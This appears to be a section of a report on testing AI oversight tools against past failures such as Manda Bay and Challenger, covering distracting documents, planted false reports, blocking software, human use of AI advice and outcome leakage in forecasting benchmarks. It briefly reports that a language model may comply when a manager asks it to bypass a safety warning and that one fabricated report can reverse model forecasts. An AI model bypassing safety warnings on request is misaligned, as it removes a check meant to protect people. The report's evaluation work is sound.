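A few misleading documents may cause most of the loss in a model's accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of text in which one passage held the answer. They kept the length constant and varied the share of the other passages that were on topic but unhelpful. In one test of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10 per cent of such passages caused 58 per cent of the total loss of accuracy.

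This happens because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the words in front of it, and text that resembles the answer gets a far larger share. In the model the researchers measured, each token from a misleading passage drew roughly 340 times as much attention as a token of meaningless filler. When misleading passages make up a tenth of the surrounding text, they draw about 97 per cent of the attention that goes to that text.

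Filtering is also of limited help. When Gao, Chen and Huang removed misleading passages step by step, accuracy improved about as much as when they removed random ones, because both made the text shorter. Removing misleading passages helped more than random removal only when almost none were left. An inquiry's report may come close to being that free of misleading material, but the text given to a working tool seldom would.

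Longer text can lower a model's accuracy even without distracting content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a test that replaced the irrelevant words with blank space, and accuracy still fell as the text grew longer. Commercial models generally lost less accuracy than open ones.

More recent results are more encouraging. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about real documents and placed each source among up to four others on a similar topic. With four similar documents added, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 70.7 per cent for GPT-5 mini and from 74.4 to 68.2 per cent for Grok 4.3. It hardly changed for Gemini 3.5 Flash, going from 73.3 to 72.6 per cent.

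Training also helps models handle irrelevant material. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents reduced one language model's scores on a diagnostic test by 30 to 40 per cent, but by only 10 per cent after its developers trained it on examples with irrelevant material.

The reply is therefore somewhat persuasive, and a developer shouldn't assume that the large losses reported in *Lost in the Noise* apply to current models. The material may also explain part of the difference, since Lee and colleagues used look-alikes written to mislead, while Luo and colleagues used real documents that happened to cover a similar subject. But a week of intelligence reports contains far more material than four extra documents.

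These tests are also easier than an oversight tool's job because, in most of them, the researchers asked a definite question with a known answer. Before Pearl Harbor, inconclusive reports named several possible targets, including Hawaii, and analysts could not know which one to ask about. In his introduction to Wohlstetter's book, the strategist Thomas Schelling warned of "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few familiar dangers.

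Forecasting is closer to the real task, and more information doesn't always improve forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved language models' forecasts in some cases and made them worse in others. It attributes the worse forecasts partly to the models relying too much on rumours and the latest reports.

### False reports and missing ones

Some noise is deliberate. An enemy planning an attack has good reason to plant reports about a different target, and a tool that reads everything will read those too. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that on every leading model they tested, a single fabricated news report reversed between 74 and 82 per cent of the forecasts that had opposed it. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, gives false information from rival AI systems as one of several reasons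 why governments will often lack adequate data to avoid surprise. Official reports on past failures usually identify the lies, so a tool that works from such a report doesn't have to detect them.

Reading everything also cannot supply information that nobody collected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Brenner writes, a political disagreement stopped American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never placed them abroad in this way before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

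He offers no experiment to support this, and a current language model can describe an unprecedented event when asked. It is harder to judge how likely that event is when the evidence is missing. An evaluator testing a tool on a past case can easily remove this difficulty by accident. If the file for Cuba includes photographs that analysts obtained only after the flights resumed, the tool has an answer that nobody had during the gap.

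### What a realistic test needs

A realistic test would start with all the information in the order it arrived. For Manda Bay, that might mean every threat report that US forces in Africa received in the three months before the attack. The tool would process each day's reports and issue its final alerts for that day before receiving the next day's. The evaluator would have to date each report by when it reached the analysts, because a message a source sent on 3 January could not have warned them if it arrived on the 7th, after the attack.

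Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, built part of such a test. They asked language models about the conflict that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. At each of eleven points between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models only news that was already public. The models' early answers predicted a quick end to the fighting, and later ones described a longer war.

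This design prevents a model from using later information. But the researchers chose the eleven moments in hindsight as turning points, partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly. The models were therefore never tested on whether they could recognize an uneventful week in which nothing needed attention. Most of the weeks an oversight tool reviewed would be like that.

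The stream should also keep the reports that contradict the true warning, including mistaken and planted ones, without labeling them as such. Earlier false alarms must stay in too. If a source had already predicted four attacks that never came, a tool should be able to trust the source's fifth report less, as the analysts did. A test that leaves out the first four reports rewards a tool for believing the fifth too easily.

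Finally, the evaluator should limit the number of alerts to what the staff could have read. Suppose the limit is three a day and the command has 30 bases. Over 90 days, a tool that picked bases at random would send 270 alerts, about nine of them for Manda Bay. One or two alerts for Manda Bay before the attack would therefore not show that the tool had detected the threat. The tool would have to flag Manda Bay much more often than the other bases, or rank it first in the final days, when soldiers could still have reached it in time.

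Secrecy makes it hard to obtain all the reports that were available before a military failure. If only an inquiry's file is available, an evaluator could add real reports from the same period about other places, first 5, then 50, then 500, and publish the tool's score at each stage. A steep fall after the first few additions would be a clear sign that the original result depended on the inquiry's selection of reports. The added reports should be plausible warnings themselves, since unrelated material distracts most models much less.

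A company testing a tool on its own past projects is in a better position, because its mail servers may still hold every message with the time it arrived, including complaints that were not followed by a failure.

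## Whether a correct warning would have changed the decision

The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers warned NASA officials directly, so nobody had to search through thousands of reports to find the warning. NASA launched anyway. The case is therefore a good test of the fourth premise, that those in charge would have acted on a correct warning and that acting would have averted the loss. It has also produced the fullest dispute over whether a better decision aid would have prevented a disaster, although that aid was only a graph.

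### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings. In January 1985, after an exceptionally cold spell in Florida, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and reached the second. Engineers call this blow-by. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any other flight before *Challenger*'s final launch. The forecast for that launch was 26 to 29°F, below freezing.

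Witnesses described the teleconference to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986. Thiokol's engineers sent NASA 13 charts and recommended against launching below 53°F. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

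Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers approved the launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the rocket would fail and had been unable to do so.

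Even someone who knew the joints perfectly could not have given that proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Suppose an oversight tool had correctly given each of the six joints an independent one-in-six chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure would have been about 67 per cent (1 − (5/6)^6), but the tool could not have proved that any particular joint would leak.

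### The graph that might have stopped the launch

In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, Tufte (1997) blamed the way the engineers presented their evidence. Their charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. Tufte scored the O-ring damage on each flight and plotted the scores against temperature.

All four launches below 66°F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer launches whose O-rings could be inspected. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest launches being among the seven with damage would have been about 0.4 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the 66°F dividing line comes from looking at the results. But the temperature forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was also about 37 degrees lower than the temperature at any launch without damage.

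Tufte wrote that with the right graph or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He acknowledged the pressure to launch but noted that NASA had delayed many other flights for good reasons.

Tufte also observed that people from different disciplines draw lessons from the accident that favour their own methods. They imply that it would not have happened "if only the engineers and managers had the skills of field X". His own argument about graphs fits this description rather well, as do later claims about AI.

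### The engineers' reply

Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that Tufte's graph used data the engineers didn't have. The engineers knew the calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other data, and received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because an O-ring's temperature also depended on how long the shuttle had stood in the cold.

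An evaluator who gave Tufte's table to an AI tool would be giving it information that Boisjoly had asked for but never received. A tool with access to NASA's launch records might have helped by finding the temperatures itself. To test this, an evaluator would have to give the tool the scattered records and see whether it looked for the temperatures without being told to.

Robison and colleagues also criticized Tufte for plotting the wrong kind of damage. His score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. On the 53°F flight, leaking gas had blackened the grease over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees in two joints, while on the 75°F flight it had left only a light grey mark over 30 to 40 degrees. This is a fair point about the engineers' reasoning, but plotting blow-by alone wouldn't make the graph more persuasive. Only two flights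 in Tufte's table had blow-by, one cold and one warm, and NASA officials used that same comparison against the engineers.

Robison and colleagues' third objection, that Tufte mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, is weaker. The commission's plot of the damaged flights, which Tufte reproduces, labels the temperatures as calculated joint temperatures. Even if they are right, the January 1985 flight would still be among the four coldest launches at its air temperature of 64°F, and all four had damage.

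Finally, they wrote that Tufte had misunderstood the recommendation. The engineers suspected that cold made the rings less reliable but did not claim to have shown it. They argued against launching so far outside the conditions of earlier flights. They privately believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the problem, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign. The engineers saw blow-by at 75°F as a further sign that the joint was unsafe, while NASA officials took it as evidence that cold was not to blame.

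Boisjoly had an interest in defending his conduct, but the wider evidence was mixed. In a laboratory test, an O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Yet the rings had held in four ground firings at 47 to 50°F. Tufte considered these firings barely relevant, while Robison and colleagues argued that the firings stressed the joints more than a real launch does.

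The leak test that NASA ran before each flight was also a possible cause of joint damage. According to the Presidential Commission, as NASA raised the pressure of the test, the share of flights with damage in another joint, at the nozzle, rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent, and then to 88 per cent. An AI tool that searched the records for correlations might have attributed the damage to the leak test as readily as to the weather.

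Tufte's graph could still have made a difference. It would have given NASA the numbers its officials asked for and put the 75°F flight in context. Because Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice, the graph only had to keep Thiokol's managers from changing their minds. But they had accepted the recommendation against launching even without the graph, and dropped it when their main customer objected. Tufte's claim that nobody would have dared to launch is therefore too strong.

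### How NASA came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave another reason to doubt that one more chart would have changed the decision. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she began by studying rule violations as misconduct but came to a more complex explanation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced the normalisation of deviance, as engineers and managers found a technical reason to tolerate each new sign of damage. Barkett and colleagues later applied the concept to AI companies.

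The second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with 0.053 inches of erosion on one O-ring. NASA and Thiokol traced it to a fault in the putty that protected the joint. They then added the flight to what they called the experience base, and later damage seemed acceptable to them if it was no worse.

They treated the effect of cold much the same way. In February 1985, Thiokol told NASA that low temperature had made blow-by more likely on the previous month's flight and that the next flight could behave the same way. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". When NASA's senior officials reviewed the next flight two weeks later, the presentation included nothing about temperature.

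In August, a briefing at NASA headquarters described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak test and met certain other conditions.

An AI tool that warned about O-rings in January 1986 would have been warning people who had discussed the problem for months and already had reasons to accept the risk. A warning in 1981, before those reasons had accumulated, might have been more likely to change a decision, but there was also much less evidence then.

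### New information and added influence

An oversight tool can help by identifying a danger that nobody has pointed out (information value) or by repeating an earlier warning and getting people to act on it this time (added influence). Primer's account of Manda Bay is a claim about information value, because Primer says that nobody had connected the three reports. For *Challenger*, a tool that warned against launching in the cold would have needed added influence, since Boisjoly and his colleagues had spent the evening giving the same warning.

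Some officials may already know of a warning that others have never heard. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager who took part in the teleconference, confirmed that he had decided not to refer the matter to the next level of management. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of Thiokol's initial recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought a launch "highly unlikely" if they had known all the facts. That judgement was made with hindsight, but it suggests that software that simply forwarded Thiokol's charts to those officials might have helped more than a better analysis of the O-rings.

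The benefit of a warning depends on how much it changes what people do. Suppose a disaster will happen unless someone acts. Let *a*₀ be the chance that the people in charge act without the tool, *a*₁ the chance that they act with it, and *e* the chance that acting prevents the loss. The tool then reduces the chance of disaster by

(*a*₁ − *a*₀)·*e*

If nobody has noticed the danger, *a*₀ might be 2 per cent and *a*₁ 40 per cent. With *e* at 90 per cent, the tool lowers the chance of disaster by about 34 percentage points. If engineers have already given a forceful warning, *a*₀ might be 30 per cent, and with *a*₁ and *e* unchanged the tool lowers the chance by only 9 points.

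A retrospective case test would pass a tool that gave a correct warning, whether or not the warning would have changed the decision. The evaluator checks only whether the tool warned, not whether anyone else had, so the test doesn't measure whether the warning added information. It also doesn't measure the tool's added influence, because nobody has to make a decision after reading the output. An evaluator could partly correct for known information by discarding the tool's warnings that already appear in the case file and scoring the rest. For *Challenger*, this would remove the warning about the cold. Measuring influence requires an experiment in which people make decisions with and without the tool.

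The value of *e* is also uncertain for *Challenger*. Waiting for a warmer day would probably have saved the crew on that flight, but the next shuttle would have had the same joints. NASA had already judged a two-year pause for a redesign too long. A successful warning about the cold might therefore only have postponed a disaster, unless it also persuaded NASA to fix the joint.

### Software that can refuse approval

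One solution to people ignoring warnings is to give the software the power to stop them. *Harness as an Asset* claims that its system, the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), "structurally addresses" the weakness that *Challenger* exposed. Experts turn safety limits into rules that a computer can check, and neither the AI nor its ordinary users can change those rules. If a design breaks one, the software reports a hard failure. A team that wants to proceed anyway has to formally negotiate an exception, which leaves a dated record of the decision.

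Robison and colleagues mention that the boosters had a certification limit of 40°F. Software that enforced this limit might have worked very well in 1986. It would have blocked *Challenger* and none of the 24 earlier flights, without needing a theory about O-rings. Unlike Boisjoly, it would not have had to persuade his managers. If it had also sent NASA's senior officials a request for an exception, they would have learned about the dispute.

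It is easy to pick out the 53°F limit now that we know what went wrong. In 1981, a rule against any O-ring erosion would have seemed just as sensible, and it would have stopped the programme after its second flight. *Harness as an Asset* acknowledges that its guarantees depend on the rules people have written. The 53°F limit would not have been among those rules, because Thiokol's engineers proposed it only on the night before Challenger's launch.

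NASA also had a formal way to block a launch. In July 1985, after both O-rings in a nozzle joint had eroded, booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy imposed a launch constraint. This required officials to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, not to the kind of joint that failed in 1986.

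The waivers left the sort of record that CAAF would create. A document discussed at a hearing of the Presidential Commission justified the first waiver by saying that a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch had confirmed that the second O-ring was in place. NASA believed that at this pressure, the putty could hide a fault in the first ring. Two entries in the record also said, mistakenly, that the problem had been resolved. NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to more senior managers, but those managers apparently never heard about this one. Software could have made sure that they heard about it, but not that they rejected the reason for the waiver.

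*Harness as an Asset* tested its system on two simulated engineering problems, one about automated driving and one about a chemical reactor, in which no design could satisfy all the requirements. With a small OpenAI model, the system reported the conflict in all 50 runs. Groups of AI agents that debated or checked each other's work missed it in all 80 of their runs. This is good evidence that fixed rules help software notice contradictions. But the experiments included no managers facing a deadline, so they don't show whether people would respect the block.

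### The cost of blocking

A low threshold for stopping a launch is easy to defend when lives are at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses *Challenger* to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Suppose losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as postponing a launch. Postponing is then worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than 1 in 1,000. NASA's managers told the commission that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. By the engineers' estimate, NASA should have waited if waiting would have removed the risk.

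But the engineers' figure was for launches in general. A tool that blocked every launch with a risk above 1 in 1,000 would have blocked all of them, including the 24 that returned safely. Price anticipates this objection and replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. That reply works well for Boisjoly, who knew the booster joints intimately. But people would need to see a record of accurate warnings from an AI tool before trusting it in a similar way, and a test on past disasters can't provide one.

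False alarms also do more harm when a tool can block work than when it only gives advice. Suppose the agency with 10,000 projects uses a tool that catches 9 of 10 disasters but also blocks about 100 sound projects for a month each. Those delays add up to more than eight years. The agency might accept this if the nine disasters would kill people, but probably not if they would only waste money.

Managers would soon learn that about 11 blocks in 12 are false, and approving exceptions would become routine. If they overrode nine blocks in ten without looking closely at the reasons, the tool would stop about one disaster and delay ten sound projects. Mulloy's waivers show how exceptions can become routine even when the problem is real, since each of the six flights came back safely.

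### Whether people follow AI advice

Most oversight tools can only advise, so their value depends on how people use the advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI was the more accurate of the two, adding a person usually made the result worse.

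Those systems are old, but better models don't automatically solve the problem. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Some left out important symptoms when describing the case to the model, and others didn't adopt a correct suggestion.

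A retrospective case test resembles the part of this experiment in which the model worked alone. The evaluator gives the tool a complete file and reads its whole answer, whereas a busy manager might give it half the facts and skim the reply.

People can also trust AI too much. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received advice without errors, even though all 44 had been trained in using AI. The study was small, and because it had no group without AI, it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

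It would therefore be wrong to assume that people will ignore an AI tool or that they will obey it. The participants in these experiments also had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas Thiokol's managers risked angering their largest customer, and Mulloy would have had to reverse a judgement he had already defended six times.

### A more persuasive warning

AI might be better at winning such arguments than Boisjoly was, but Brenner doubts that it can persuade people who have already made up their minds. He cites the head of Israel's military intelligence in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal despite ample evidence that it intended to. He also notes that senior American officers refused in 1941 to war-game an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. These examples show how stubborn officials can be, but nobody has tested how these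 officials would have responded to a modern AI system.

Recent experiments give more reason for optimism. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is very different from delaying a shuttle, and donors don't face pressure from a customer. Still, Boisjoly testified that he stopped arguing when it was clear nobody would listen. A tool could have kept arguing, answered the point about the 75°F flight and adapted its explanation to each manager.

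But a persuasive tool would be just as persuasive when it was wrong. In the agency with 10,000 projects, suppose managers act on 20 per cent of the tool's warnings, whether true or false. They stop about 2 disasters and disrupt 20 sound projects. If a more eloquent version gets them to act on 60 per cent, they stop about 5 disasters and disrupt 60 sound projects. The agency gains only if preventing about 3 more disasters outweighs disrupting 40 more sound projects. To improve this trade-off, the tool would have to help managers tell its true warnings from its false ones, for example by giving accurate probabilities or evidence they can check.

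Brenner also expects future AI to be highly persuasive, and he sees this as a danger. He argues that a machine with a point of view will defend it and can be surprised like anyone else. Managers who had grown used to accepting its arguments might also stop listening to an engineer who disagreed.

The people who wanted to launch could have used AI as well. Lund testified that Hardy's and Mulloy's objections made him wonder what he had missed, and that Mulloy then gave "a very strong and forthright rationale" for his view of the joint. *Harness as an Asset* warns that an ordinary language model may comply when a manager asks it to bypass a safety warning. A model asked to make the case for launching *Challenger* could have cited plenty of evidence, such as the four successful ground firings, the blow-by on a warm day and 24 safe returns.

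## Testing on reconstructed past cases with the outcome hidden

Past cases can show whether a tool would have given a warning and how many sound projects it would also have flagged, but not whether managers would have listened. The test works only if the evaluator keeps the outcome hidden. The outcome can leak in through the choice of cases, the documents the tool reads, the model inside the tool, or the grader.

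| Where the outcome gets in | Example | What can keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of cases | The evaluator picks Manda Bay, and the day before the attack | Drawing cases from a list that existed before the outcomes |
| The tool's documents | A web page from 2019 carries a headline from 2020 | Copies that somebody saved at the time |
| The model | The training data describe the attack | A disguised case, a more recent case or an older model |
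| The grader | "Security may worsen" counts as a warning | A fixed criterion, with the outcome and the author hidden |

Blocking only some of these routes isn't enough. The Israeli exercise about the 1973 war hides the outcome from the cadets, but the people who prepare the reports know how the war began, and that may affect which reports they include.

### Why a search engine's date filter is not enough

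Many AI tools search the web, so to recreate an as-of date, researchers usually set the search engine to return only pages from before that date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works.

Researchers took 393 Metaculus questions with known answers and collected about 100 pages for each through Google, using a date filter set to the day the question opened. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b language model then rated how much each page revealed. A third of the pages contained information from after the filter date. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, these figures rose to 81 and 55 per cent. The ratings were fairly reliable, matching human labels on 76 per cent of a sample of 134 pages,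 and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Some leaks came from old pages that their owners had updated. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a 2017 missile database that now listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023. Other pages displayed the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

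Missing information can also reveal an answer. One question was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and Google returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war. This kind of leak is especially hard to filter out because no sentence states the answer. Similarly, a company's current staff list would show that a project had survived if it still included the project's team.

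Leakage was more common with older filter dates, with about 46 per cent of pages containing information from after the filter date when it was in 2021, compared with 27 per cent when it was in 2025. A test with a filter date in December 2019, just before the attack on Manda Bay, would probably leak at least as much as one with a date in 2021.

To measure how leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than answering 0.5 every time. Its score improved to 0.108 with the pages that leaked most.

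That difference is larger than the average effect across all questions, because the researchers chose the 93 questions for having at least one page that revealed the answer. If leaks improved the score by 0.134 on 41 per cent of questions and not at all on the rest, the average gain would be about 0.055. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, so a misreading could have affected both.

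Some researchers keep live search but add more filters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined a date filter, limits on data tools, a block on sites that report the answers and a language model that screened the results. An audit still flagged later information in 1.5 per cent of the remaining results. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, found a similar rate, 1.37 per cent, in their own system. Even these low rates add up when a tool reads many results. If each result has an independent 1.5 per cent chance of leaking, a tool that reads 50 results has a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − 0.985^50), although many such leaks would not reveal the answer.

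### Saving the documents before the outcome

It is safer to search copies of web pages saved before the outcome. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind with hundreds of questions, each with its own tens of thousands of web pages. FutureSearch, the company behind it, has since released larger editions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. According to FutureSearch, the questions cover October to December 2025.

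BTF-2 can detect a difference of 0.004 between two Brier scores. The rough estimate of 0.055 for leaks through Google is more than ten times as large, so leaks could easily hide the differences that researchers want to measure. FutureSearch reports that its own agent, the best so far, scored 0.112 on the third edition's yes-or-no questions in the summer of 2026.

A saved collection can still leak the outcome through the order of its search results. The first edition used a live Google search to rank pages and then dropped those outside the collection. Later events can make an obscure page rank higher, a problem that El Lahib and colleagues note the developers acknowledged. Similarly, if thousands of employees opened an engineer's ignored memo after a failure, the company's search engine might now put that memo first.

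Reconstructing a case also requires a saved collection of material from before the event. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has saved news pages since 2016, so an evaluator could recover much of the public news from before the attack on Manda Bay, but not the threat reports that reached analysts.

Most of these tests require a forecast at a single moment, whereas an oversight tool has to monitor continuously. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news day by day from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026. AI agents started with about 7.1 million saved articles and received another 244,000 during the replay. They could revise their forecasts on 330 questions at any time.

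The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, gave the right answer as its first choice on 25 per cent of the questions. That is much better than 25 per cent would be on yes-or-no questions, because the agents had to think of the possible answers themselves. But several agents were so overconfident that they scored worse than if they had made no forecasts.

FutureSim also revealed a weakness that a test at a single date would have missed. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced from day to day without updating them, until the researchers added instructions to do so. An oversight tool with this weakness could review a project's file carefully in January but fail to update its assessment when a warning arrived in March.

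However, the agents received all the questions at the start, so they didn't have to notice which developments deserved attention. The researchers also generated the questions from Al Jazeera articles that reported the outcomes, which brings back the bias that Paleka and colleagues found in questions written from the news.

### Writing the questions without knowing the answers

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to hide the outcome both when they wrote the questions and when the agents answered them. In their benchmark, FABench, agents answer 287 questions as of 1 July 2026.

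Some questions concern scheduled announcements. An AI agent finds an upcoming release in a calendar published before 1 July, and a template turns it into a question. One such question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the first quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures, so nobody can choose it to suit the result.

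Other questions concern one-off events, such as elections and drug approvals, that were already pending in the news or on Polymarket, a betting site. Using events that were already pending avoids questions like the one about a body in a Detroit trash can.

The agents research each question in an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before 1 July, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. The archive's search engine ranks pages using only information from before that date. Agents can also search the live web, but a language model reviews the pages first and withholds those that contain later information or have unclear timing.

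This reviewer receives the page and the as-of date, but not the question or the answer. Wang and colleagues explain this choice with an example from another system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter does receive the answer. That filter withheld a correct prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, that a forecaster at the time could have read. A filter that removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones makes the evidence more misleading than it originally was.

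The reviewing model withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found later information in only 14 that it had previously let through. The second review may have missed the same things as the first, but the archive results are better evidence that few harmful leaks remained. The archive contains nothing from after 1 July, yet it provided about four-fifths of the benefit that agents got from the archive and the web together. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Brier score improved from 0.214 without documents to 0.183 with the archive and 0.176 with both.

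All eight models forecast better with documents than without them. On 54 questions that matched Polymarket bets, the best models did about as well as the market. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average score, with or without documents, was worse than if they had answered 0.5.

In some of these cases, the evidence available at the time was wrong. The models gave Disney's live-action *Moana* a 72 to 99 per cent chance of earning more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, because industry forecasts were well above that. It earned $43.1 million. An oversight tool would have the same problem if every progress report on a failing project was optimistic.

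FABench's first release did not fully follow its design. The AI agents that wrote the first questions on geopolitics, sport, culture, health and weather searched the open web, so they could see some outcomes. Human experts also made the final selection of Polymarket questions after all of them had been settled.

As with the question about Queen Elizabeth's age, the timing may also have given away some answers. Some questions had deadlines as late as the end of 2026, but the researchers included only questions that had been resolved by mid-September. Wang and colleagues give the example of whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September, which could have been resolved by mid-September only if the answer was yes. This may help explain why 62 per cent of the answers were yes. An evaluator could avoid the problem by waiting until every deadline had passed.

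FABench's questions are about public events, not failing projects, so its scores are weak evidence of how well an oversight tool would work. Its method is more useful, because an agency could use it to write questions from a list of pending projects.

### Keeping the outcome from the model

Removing the outcome from the documents doesn't help if the model learned it in training, and telling the model to ignore it is unreliable. The evaluator can instead disguise the case, choose events from after the training cutoff, or use a model whose training data ends before the events.

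**Masking names and dates.** Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tested how much a disguise changes the results. They had language models play French residents during an epidemic and decide which of their usual contacts would continue. An epidemic model then used these decisions to forecast hospital admissions in the autumn of 2020. For one language model, GPT-4o mini, the researchers compared three versions of the instructions:

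| Version | What the model saw | Forecast error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper masking | No country, and the epidemic described in words such as "high" and "rising steeply" | 1,380 |
| Main version | France and exact case numbers, but no dates or disease name | 1,298 |
| Full disclosure | COVID-19, France and the calendar week | 1,241 |

Naming the epidemic reduced the error by only 4 per cent, and deeper masking increased it by 6 per cent. Mao and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend much on how easy the epidemic is to identify, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the training data influenced them.

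A less reassuring explanation for the three similar results is that the model recognised COVID-19 every time despite the disguise. The main version described a respiratory disease in France, with 1.6 million cases and 33 weeks of restrictions. The deeper masking removed useful numbers as well as clues, so the 6 per cent increase doesn't show that the model had relied on memory.

The identifying details that masking removes are often the evidence. To disguise *Challenger*, an evaluator would have to remove the shuttle, the O-rings and the cold morning in Florida, which would leave almost nothing to analyse. Moving the problem to a pump in a chemical plant instead would change the engineering.

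Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff can make a large difference to its score. In *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 69.2 per cent of questions correctly without any documents. Excluding questions that opened before its August 2025 cutoff lowered the figure to 52.7 per cent. Part of the drop may have come from harder questions or less up-to-date background knowledge.

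Li and colleagues had the same protection in their study of the 2026 Middle East conflict, and they left repeated and conflicting reports in the news they gave the models. But hindsight still shaped their choice of dates. The first of the eleven moments they tested was 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and one question was whether the United States was likely to strike Iran. Many analysts were probably asking this at the time, but an evaluator needs hindsight to know to choose that date.

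Testing on recent events doesn't prevent leaks through the documents either. One answer that the study quotes for 28 February mentions Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline places on 3 March. The researchers may have misdated the answer, or a news site may have updated an article before they collected it.

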